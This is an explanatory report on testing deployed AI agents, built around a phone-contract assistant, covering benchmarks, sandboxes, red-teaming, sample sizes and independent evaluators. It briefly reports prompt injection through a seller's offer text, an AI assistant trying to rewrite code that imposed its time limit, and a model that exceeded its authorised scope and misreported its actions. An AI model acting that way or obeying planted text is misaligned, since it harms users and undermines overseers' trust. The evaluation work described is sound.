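# Testing deployed AI agents: dynamic evaluations, sandboxes, red-teaming and longitudinal studies

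## Four ways of testing an AI agent, and what a fixed benchmark leaves out

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, with little human intervention. Companies sell agents that write software, browse the web and handle customer service. Testers usually evaluate an AI system with a static benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring. They run it once per system, and it stays the same whatever the system does. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (*Nature*, 2025), Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues argued that static benchmarks are not enough for agents and called for dynamic tests that resemble real use, including tests in safety sandboxes, red-teaming and longitudinal studies.

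In a dynamic evaluation, the tasks, the environment or the other parties change between runs or respond to what the agent does. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can act without reaching real systems. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs play an adversary and try to make the system fail. A longitudinal study measures the same agents or the same users repeatedly, over weeks or longer.

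### The parts of an agent

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness. The model only produces output, mostly text. The harness gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The US standards body NIST makes the same distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. One model can behave quite differently in two harnesses, so a test result describes the model and harness together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point.

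A tool is anything the harness lets the model use, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment form. In a tool call, the model writes out which tool it needs and with what inputs, the harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Some tools only read information, while others write, meaning they change something outside the agent. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which reports on a 2025 workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools partly on this basis, and also distinguishes actions by whether they can be reversed and whether their effects linger.

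The transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer at the end of a run that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

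Not everyone defines agents this way. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report no consensus on a definition among experts at a workshop that the Brookings Institution hosted with two universities, and suggest treating agency as a matter of degree. For a tester, the label matters less than which tools the system can use, especially those that can change data.

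### A better phone contract

Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant "get me a better mobile phone contract". The assistant retrieves a list of contracts from a price-comparison website, selects the best one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. The first two steps only involve reading information, but the last three commit the user to something, and undoing them may take money or many phone calls.

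A tester could easily turn this into a static benchmark by writing 200 cases, each with a customer's needs and a dozen offers, working out the best offer in each, and counting how often the model picks it. A model that scores 95% is good at comparing tariffs, but the benchmark tests only one of the five steps, as if the step before it had gone well.

First, a fixed benchmark leaves out errors that build up over several steps. If the agent gets each of the five steps right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes the whole job with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the job really takes 20 tool calls, the figure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Assuming independence can mislead in either direction, because an agent may notice a slip and repair it, or it may misread a contract's minimum term at the start and carry the mistake into everything that follows. Tabassi and colleagues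 note that most benchmarks cover minutes to hours, while agents in use can run for longer and accumulate the results of their earlier actions.

A fixed benchmark that grades only the final answer also misses side effects. The assistant might find the right contract but cancel the old one too early, so that the user loses a phone number. Gabriel and colleagues describe a similar failure in which a lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it beyond the in-house team. They also cite a real case in which an AI research assistant, given a strict time limit, tried to rewrite the code that imposed it.

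The tester also wrote all 200 sets of offers and had no reason to lie in them. On a real comparison site, the sellers supply some of the text. A dishonest seller could add a line telling any AI assistant to rank that seller's tariff first, or to send the fee to a different account. This is called prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads to make it serve someone other than its user. NIST lists it among the security risks specific to agents, along with the risk that an agent pursues the wrong objective without being attacked.

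An assistant with memory uses last year's notes about the customer, which may be out of date. Two customers with the same needs but different histories can then get different advice, and a single score averages over these differences. The other parties also react. The old provider may answer the cancellation with a counter-offer, and may be using its own agent. Simulating these parties only partly solves the problem, since Tabassi and colleagues consider current simulations of human behaviour poor proxies.

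Some effects develop slowly. After several good switches, a user may stop reading contracts and miss a bad clause. Gabriel and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence, and about assistants that shape which information and opportunities reach their users. Their evidence comes from companion chatbots. When the company behind Replika changed its model and added safeguards in 2023, many users were reportedly devastated. This case concerns emotional attachment and applies only loosely to phone contracts, but it shows a harm that depends on months of prior use and would not appear in any single session.

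### When the agent can act but the environment stays fixed

Some static benchmarks have the agent operate software rather than answer a list of questions, then reset everything to the same starting state for the next run. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this fixed start matters. The team, at Meta, recorded a frontier model's successful runs and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without observing the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the script succeeded on 71.1% of tasks and the model on 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the script succeeded on 41.5% and the model on 32.7%.

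Suppose an agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and we record *k* attempts at each task. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds and can be copied is 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ. In a fully deterministic environment the copy works every time, so the script's expected score is the average of this quantity over all tasks. That average is the agent's pass@k, the expected share of tasks it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If an agent solves every task 30% of the time, a script built from ten recordings of each task has an expected score of about 97%.

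D'Oro and colleagues then varied the data, visual theme and starting screen in their own benchmark, where the model scored 45.7% and the script 6.9%. A high score on a fixed environment therefore cannot by itself show whether an agent reads the screen or repeats a memorised sequence. These results do not prove that frontier models have memorised the older benchmarks.

### The case for testing in something like real use

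Gabriel and colleagues address their recommendation to developers as the first of three steps. The other two concern guard rails and oversight, and the rules for systems of many agents. They make the recommendation partly because agents take instructions too literally or reach goals by unexpected routes, and these deviations affect real people once agents have access to e-mail and shops. Companies may be liable for them. In February 2024, a tribunal held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had offered by mistake. Because people may live with assistants for years, Gabriel and colleagues also want agents to support users' long-term wellbeing as well as satisfy their immediate requests.

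The recommendation on method is only three sentences long and does not specify how realistic a sandbox must be, how many attacks are enough or how long a study should last. It also calls for tests that are "dynamic" and "real-world" as if the two went together, but a test can easily be one without the other. For example, a simulated shop with random prices is dynamic but unrealistic, while an accurate copy of a real shop on a single day is realistic but static.

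Tabassi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a governance perspective. Their report summarises a workshop on October 14, 2025 with more than 40 experts from government, academia, civil society and industry. They argue that contained benchmarks cannot fully characterise agents' behaviour because agents work through sustained interaction with users and environments. They therefore call for field testing in settings close to deployment, through controlled pilots, red-teaming or monitored trials with real users, followed by monitoring once the agent is in service. Such tests can also reveal obstacles in an organisation's procedures. They add that if benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, nobody has a sound basis for certifying an agent.

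This is a summary of expert opinion, with no measurements of its own. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, say that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage.

A small pilot offers some evidence that the choice of method changes the result. NIST (2025) put chatbot applications through three kinds of test: a predefined set of prompts, red-teaming by people trying to break the application's rules, and field testing by people using it for an ordinary purpose. Expert annotators' labels fed into risk scores from 0 (lowest risk) to 10. A travel planner scored lowest on the fixed prompts, at 0.72, against 3.52 under red-teaming and 3.06 in field testing, while a meal planner scored highest on them, at 6.30, against 3.74 under red-teaming and 3.56 in field testing. The sizes of these gaps deserve little weight,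 because the applications were chatbots rather than agents, each fixed set held only a handful of prompts, and the annotators' questions varied somewhat between the kinds of test.

### What fixed benchmarks do well

Static benchmarks are still useful, and few of their critics say otherwise. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists agent failures that they overlook, from missing tool calls to excessive refusals, but also says they are valuable because they are standardised, repeatable and easy to compare across models. Changing the test weakens each of these advantages.

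NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to run automated tests on every change to the agent, which is more often than anyone could run a field trial. A fixed set of old tasks is also the natural way to check that an update has not broken something that used to work.

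This last use partly answers the common complaint, made in *AgentPulse* (2026), that benchmarks are snapshots while agents change from week to week. A team can rerun an inexpensive benchmark every week. The complaint is stronger against published scores, which often describe a version that customers no longer use.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) concludes that benchmarks capture coarse differences in capability but become unreliable for fine ones. In its experiments, Qwen3-32B beat the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on SWE-bench, which consists of real software issues to fix, but did substantially worse on a test of code completion. A buyer can reasonably use a benchmark to rule out the weakest phone assistants, but not to choose between the top two when their scores differ by one point.

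*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. It is easy to score whether the assistant picked the cheapest tariff, but harder to score whether it should have asked before cancelling. The guidance recommends a "layered" approach that combines automated tests with red-teaming, agent tests and other methods.

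### Four questions

Each of the four methods answers a question that a static benchmark leaves open, and each gives something up in return.

| Method | Question it answers | In the phone-contract case | What a static benchmark does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change or other parties respond? | Offers, page layouts and the old provider's replies differ between runs | Gives every system identical tasks |
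| Sandbox | What does the agent do when it is free to act and nothing real is at stake? | The agent uses copies of the comparison site, the providers and the bank | Needs no replica and little containment |
| Red-teaming | Can someone who wants the agent to fail make it fail? | A tester hides an instruction in one of the offers | Gives a score that does not depend on an attacker's skill |
| Longitudinal study | How do the agent and its users change over time? | Testers follow the same customers for a year | Delivers a result within hours |

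The four methods can be combined, because their names describe different aspects of testing. A sandbox is where a test runs, red-teaming is an adversarial approach to the system, a dynamic test is one that changes, and a longitudinal study is one that runs over a long period. OSWorld, for example, is a static benchmark that runs inside a sandbox. Red-teaming can also take place in a sandbox or, with more risk, on a live service.

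Some of the losses in the table are also smaller than they look. A tester can generate delays and layout changes from a recorded random seed, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests, so that another laboratory can reproduce them exactly. The limits of a sandbox are harder to remove. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, simulation is essential for covering rare events, but its mismatch with the real world remains a core limitation. A sandbox also protects outsiders only while its containment holds, and containment failed in several tests in 2026.

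The word "sandbox" also has a legal meaning. Under the EU AI Act's *Measures in Support of Innovation*, a regulatory sandbox is a controlled framework in which a company develops and tests an innovative AI system for a limited time. A public authority supervises the work under a plan that it and the company have agreed. The company receives an exit report that it can use to help demonstrate compliance. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation by August 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the original deadline by a year. A regulatory sandbox may include testing in real-world conditions, which a technical sandbox exists to prevent. From here on, "sandbox" means the technical kind.

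One test of the phone assistant could combine all four methods. The testers build the copied websites in a sandbox, let prices and replies vary, plant hostile text in some of the offers, and keep the same agent working for eight weeks with its memory intact. Such a test comes closer to real use than any one method alone, but its failures are harder to explain. If the agent pays the wrong account in week six, the cause may be the planted text, a stale note in its memory or a new page layout, and the testers will need simpler runs to tell which. The customers are also simulated, so the test can't show whether real people stop reading their contracts. That requires a study of real people, preferably a randomised controlled trial, which assigns them by chance to use the assistant or do without it.

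## Planning the test: what to ask, what to test and how many runs

A test of an AI agent usually begins with a vague worry, such as that the phone-contract assistant will leave somebody without a working phone. The planner has to turn that worry into a claim that a test could prove false, then decide which version of the agent to test, how many runs to do, what will follow from each result and who will do the testing. It helps to make these choices in order, because the number of runs depends on how small a failure rate the claim allows, and the access outside testers need depends on which version they examine.

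### From a worry to a claim

The claim "The assistant handles cancellations safely" is too vague to test because it does not define an unsafe cancellation. A testable version is "The assistant never cancels a contract before the new one is confirmed." *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) similarly separates risk assessment from evaluation. A risk assessment lists possible harms, their severity and likelihood, and what the organisation will accept. An evaluation checks whether the failures happen, how often and under which conditions.

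The word "confirmed" still needs a definition. It could mean that the new provider's website showed a thank-you page, that the provider sent an e-mail, or that its database holds an active contract. The database is the safest choice, since a contract can fall through after the thank-you page appears. The tester can then compare the time of the database entry with the time of the cancellation. The planner must also choose whether to measure failures per tool call or per switch. If a switch takes 20 tool calls, one failure per 1,000 calls is about one failure in 50 switches.

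The word "never" also has to be replaced, because no finite number of runs can show that something never happens. A testable version would be that the assistant cancels too early in fewer than 1 in 1,000 switches by ordinary customers. An assistant that refuses to cancel anything would meet this standard, so the planner needs a second claim, such as that the assistant completes at least 90% of the switches customers ask for.

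The instructions to the agent need the same care. El Filali and Bedar warn about tasks that leave out a detail the grader assumes, such as a file path. If a grader expects the assistant to keep the customer's old number but nobody told it to, the test measures whether the assistant guesses correctly.

Some worries are hard to test this way. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of whether AI systems might escape human control is still young, and that companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that others could verify or falsify. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. A planner with such a worry can test narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within its authorised scope, but should not present the result as an answer to the larger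 question.

### The system under test

The next choice is whether to test the model alone or the agent that customers will use. The harness can change the result greatly, as it did for one model on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. El Filali and Bedar warn that a failure may come from a broken harness rather than a limit of the model.

The planner must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. These include filters that block certain outputs, and rules in the harness, such as one that rejects a cancellation until the new contract appears in the database.

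| What the testers run | What a good result supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, asked what it would do next | The model knows the right order of steps | Whether it keeps to that order when it has tools |
| The model in a standard harness | It does better than other models under equal conditions | How it behaves with the company's own prompts and tools |
| The full agent, safeguards off | The agent rarely attempts the failure | Whether the safeguards cause new faults |
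| The full agent, safeguards on | Customers of this version will rarely meet the failure, in conditions like those tested | How much of the result is due to the safeguards |

Running the full agent both with and without its safeguards is often worthwhile. Suppose that, with safeguards off, the assistant tries to cancel too early in 2% of switches, and that the harness blocks 95% of these attempts. Early cancellations then get through in 0.1% of switches. The company now knows that a software update that disabled the block would multiply early cancellations by 20. This calculation assumes that a blocked assistant gives up, but it might instead e-mail the old provider and ask it to cancel. That is a good reason to test the assistant and the harness together as well as separately.

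Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails in the commercial version of a model can hide its capabilities, and that rate limits may leave testers with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. They describe versions for testers that lack the usual refusals or filters. Such a version is suited to testing what malicious users could do with the model, but questions about ordinary customers need to be tested on the product as sold.

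Permissions and memory should also match the intended use. An assistant with read-only access to a bank account cannot make payments, so a test under read-only access cannot show whether it would pay the wrong provider. Similarly, a test that starts with an empty memory will miss any failure that depends on last year's notes. The planner should record the model, prompt and tool versions, the permissions, and the contents of memory at the start, and treat a change to any of them as a reason to repeat at least part of the test.

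An agent's first users are often the developer's own staff, so a company that tests only the public release has not tested the version its engineers have been using. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, describes a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR got access to the companies' most capable internal models for the assessment, including the models' raw written reasoning.

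### How many runs

Suppose the assistant cancels too early with probability *p* in any one switch, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean test cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At any higher rate, 300 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. If a million customers use the assistant to switch, a 1% rate means 10,000 early cancellations.

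| Runs with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million switches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The claim of fewer than 1 early cancellation in 1,000 switches therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. A test of 300 runs is too small to check it, because an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. To allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 1%, a test needs about 475 runs.

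Testers can use fewer runs by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose the assistant cancels too early only when the new provider's confirmation arrives late, and that confirmations are late in 2% of real switches. If 300 runs with late confirmations produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 1% of those switches, or 0.02% of all switches. Reaching the same limit with ordinary switches would take about 15,000 runs. This reduction depends on the assumption that failures happen only when confirmations are late, which testers should check with some ordinary runs.

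Repeated runs also matter because some users need an agent to succeed every time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is often written pass^k, while pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds. For the same agent and eight attempts, pass@k is above 99.99%. A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care more about pass@k. Someone who switches contract eight times over a decade needs every attempt to succeed, and the assistant would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time to give that person a 90% chance of eight good switches.

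Two assistants that both average 90% can differ widely on pass^k. One might have a 90% chance on every kind of contract, while the other always succeeds on nine kinds out of ten and always fails on the tenth. The first completes eight attempts in a row on 43% of contracts and the second on 90%. The second is also much easier to make safe, because the company can stop offering the tenth kind. Testers can tell the two apart only by running each task several times. El Filali and Bedar argue more generally that variability in agents is a signal rather than noise, and that an agent that fails occasionally may be unacceptable even with a strong average.

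Comparing two versions takes more runs than many teams expect. If an agent succeeds in 90% of 300 independent runs, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. A team needs roughly 680 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85% at the 5% significance level.

### Runs that resemble one another

All of these calculations assume that runs are independent, but runs on similar tasks are not. If the assistant misreads one provider's cancellation page, it will probably misread it again, so the tester learns little from the second run. Sharing a simulated customer, a set of instructions or a mistake in the grader can also make runs dependent.

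Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If the testers run each scenario *m* times, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, then *n* runs carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with 30 scenarios run ten times each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. The highest failure rate that a test with no failures cannot rule out then rises from 1% to a little over 5%. If all ten runs of a scenario always give the same result, the 300 runs are equivalent to only 30, and the limit is 9.5%. The correction is rough for rare failures. A test with no failures gives no direct estimate of ρ, so the planner has to take a value from earlier tests or assume a cautious one.

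Adding different scenarios is usually more useful than repeating the same ones. Late confirmations affect 2% of real switches. Even if the assistant fails every time one occurs, a set of 30 scenarios drawn at random from real switches has a 55% chance of including none and so missing the failure. Repeating each scenario ten times does not change that chance, but using 300 different scenarios reduces it to about 0.2%. A sensible plan might use 3,000 different scenarios to test the claim about early cancellations, and repeat 100 of them eight times to measure reliability.

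Scenarios written by the same person, or generated from the same template, can all miss the same problem. If nobody thought to include late confirmations, adding more runs will not reveal the problem. Real complaints and past incidents help because the test's designers did not invent them.

### Settling the decision beforehand

A result should lead to an action, and the planner should write down which result leads to which action before anyone sees the data. For 3,000 different switches with safeguards on, the rule could be:

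- With no early cancellations, the company releases the assistant.
- With one to five, it releases a restricted version that asks the customer to approve each cancellation.
- With six or more, it delays the release and repairs the agent.

The company can then calculate how likely good and bad assistants are to get each outcome. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 switches has about a 74% chance of a full release and will otherwise almost certainly get a restricted one. An assistant that fails once in 200 switches has about a 0.3% chance of avoiding delay. If the company thinks the rule is too strict or too lenient, it can change the limits or plan more runs, but it should do so before testing.

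Setting the rule late makes it easy to explain failures away. A team under pressure to launch may blame an early cancellation on the simulated provider, or make a small change and try again. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has only about a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test without a failure, but if the team makes ten attempts with changes that do not help, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. The rule should therefore set how many attempts the team gets and who decides whether a disputed run counts.

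Test results stopped a major release when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The model was expected to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that OpenAI was scrapping the release because of safety concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that the model was willing to go beyond the original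 request without checking back.

Both failures matter especially for agents. An assistant that exceeds its authority may cancel a contract that the customer wanted to keep, and one that misreports its actions may hide the cancellation from the customer and from any tester who relies on its account. The comparison with the predecessor also suggests a rule that a new version must be no worse than the one in service. This rule is easy to apply, but it permits whatever faults the old version had, and if it allows a small margin for chance, performance can get slightly worse with every release. Adding a fixed limit on the failure rate prevents this.

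Thresholds also need clear wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold cannot reliably trigger action if two expert teams with access to much of the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

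El Filali and Bedar note that the EU AI Act requires providers of some general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but does not specify what the evaluation must contain. They also note that NIST's risk management framework does not prescribe how much evaluation is enough. Companies therefore choose their own thresholds. El Filali and Bedar recommend keeping the test suites, thresholds and grading logic as evidence for later audits, so that outsiders can check whether the company followed its own rules.

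### Who tests, and with what access

Whoever runs the test needs enough access to find failures and enough freedom to report them. The usual candidates differ in how much of each they have.

| Who tests | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Knows the system and can test every change | Works for the company that wants to launch |
| Contractor | Brings skills that the company lacks | Depends on the client for fees and further work |
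| Public institute | Has no commercial stake in the release | Often gets only the time and access that the company grants |
| Embedded evaluator | Sees internal data and can question staff | Works inside the company on the company's terms |

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access lets testers send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access adds a full view of the internals and lets testers retrain the model. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access and substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access and comprehensive information when capabilities change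 sharply or the release depends on the result. Their scheme covers dangerous capabilities of models. Testers of an agent also need its harness, permissions and transcripts.

Time is often the scarcest of these. Charnock and colleagues report that the private evaluator Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets testers build tests for the particular system, find bugs in those tests and repeat surprising results, so they miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms. Longer testing also takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

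Deeper access also carries security risks, because outsiders could leak what they learn or have it stolen. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in one and probed METR's public infrastructure in the other, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage such risks with safeguards common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and logs of every access.

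### METR inside Anthropic

Two of METR's assessments in 2026 show how much these terms can vary. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and could see the model's reasoning. METR ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

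In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It gave up the right to veto METR's publications, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

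On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff between August 12 and October 29 and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

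METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to remove any non-public information from this report, a broader scope than the categories it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference.

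Anthropic's reason is partly convincing, because details that helped competitors would also speed up the development that METR was measuring. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still cannot check the reasoning, which matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

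Heavy redaction can be avoided. In its report on the four companies earlier in the year, METR said that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted original, assessed the redactions against four criteria and tried to mark each place where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

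Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also thinks access is not enough by itself, and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

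Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR later disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that it will contradict the company in public, though in that case the two agreed about the overall risk. The disagreement does not address the objection about authority, because Anthropic granted METR access voluntarily.

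Legislation can partly address that point. In July 2026, Illinois adopted the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Such laws probably won't cover the company behind a phone assistant, but it can write similar protections into its contract with an outside tester. The company's own team could run the 3,000 switches while the tester adds a few hundred new scenarios and regrades a random sample of transcripts. The contract should specify the version under test, the number of working days and the permitted grounds for redaction. It should also give the tester the right to publish and set a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

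## Dynamic evaluation: tests that respond and change

Testers call an evaluation "dynamic" for four reasons. A program may write new tasks for each run, the environment may change while the agent works, a simulated user may answer the agent's messages, or another party may learn from earlier rounds and change its behavior. A test can have one of these features without the others, and each exposes different failures.

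### Tasks written for each run

To generate tasks for the phone assistant, a tester writes a template with a customer, a current contract and a dozen offers. A program fills in the prices, data allowances, minimum terms and notice periods at random. It should work out the best offer from these numbers before it writes the web pages, so that every task comes with a correct answer. A language model can vary the wording, but somebody then has to check that the text still matches the numbers.

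New tasks show whether the agent can compare contracts it has never seen, because it can't have memorised the answers. The program can also generate tasks that target the agent's weaknesses. Wong's July 2025 conference talk, *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, describes "task elicitation", which generates tasks adaptively to find weaknesses that current benchmarks may not cover. For example, if the agent makes mistakes with long notice periods, the program writes more contracts that have them.

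The failure rate on such a set differs from the rate in ordinary use. Suppose the assistant fails on half of all contracts with long notice periods and on 1% of the rest. If 40% of the generated tasks have long notice periods, it fails on about 21% of them. If only 2% of real contracts have long notice periods, it fails on about 2% of customers' switches. Testers should therefore report a failure rate for each kind of contract and weight the two rates by how often each kind occurs in practice. Generating more contracts also does not test cases that the template leaves out.

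### Environments that change during a run

In a dynamic evaluation, the tester keeps the state of a simulated world in a database and writes a list of events that change it, such as an offer expiring or a bank page that stops responding. Each event needs a trigger, which can be a time on a simulated clock or an action by the agent. These tests show whether an agent notices that something it read earlier is no longer true.

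Agents can notice a change and still respond to it poorly as a group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between two services, A and B, after A's capacity had risen. The last capacity report still listed A's capacity as zero, but in one condition the agents also saw a record that A had just completed a job. At one point nine agents had jobs left, and the published figures imply that A could take six and B two. If all nine chose A, they completed six jobs and left B idle. Had each chosen A independently with probability 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average, and with perfect coordination they would have completed eight. In a test with a single agent, choosing A would have counted as correct.

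Testers can make more mistakes when the environment changes during a test. An offer may expire in the database while the copied website still displays it, and the grader then counts a fault in the test as the agent's failure. Some agents will also complete the task without triggering the change, so their success doesn't show how they would handle it.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is usually a second language model given a character, a goal, some private facts and rules about when to reveal them. For instance, a simulated customer might be told to seek a price below £20 a month and to mention a planned move only if the agent asks about it. Such a test can show whether the agent asks useful questions and keeps track of details the user gives in pieces.

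Whether an agent receives information all at once or in pieces can change which model scores higher. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a fully booked clinic. An agent had to fit in urgent patients before their deadlines and rebook each routine patient whose appointment it took. In half of the scenarios, each urgent patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts were spread over two to five calls. When one agent handled all the calls, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded with 88.7% of patients who gave all the facts in one call, and Claude Opus 5 with 83.3%. When the facts were spread over several calls, Sonnet 5 fell to 59.6%, while Opus 5 stayed at 84.6%. A benchmark that put every fact into one prompt would have favoured Sonnet 5, even though it did much worse than Opus 5 when the facts came in pieces.

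The main weakness is that simulated users behave better than real ones. They read long messages, answer every question and rarely leave. Suppose one assistant asks six questions and then finds the right contract 95% of the time, while another asks two and succeeds 85% of the time. With a patient simulated customer, the first assistant scores higher. But if each question makes 10% of real customers give up, the first assistant finds the right contract for 0.9⁶ × 0.95, or about 50% of them, and the second for 0.9² × 0.85, or about 69%. The 10% is invented, but a company could estimate its own figure from records of abandoned conversations.

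A simulated user can also reveal a private fact too early, agree to whatever the agent proposes, or stray from its assigned goal. Testers should decide before the test whether runs with these errors will count, and should read a sample of the simulated user's messages to check for them.

### Counterparts that learn

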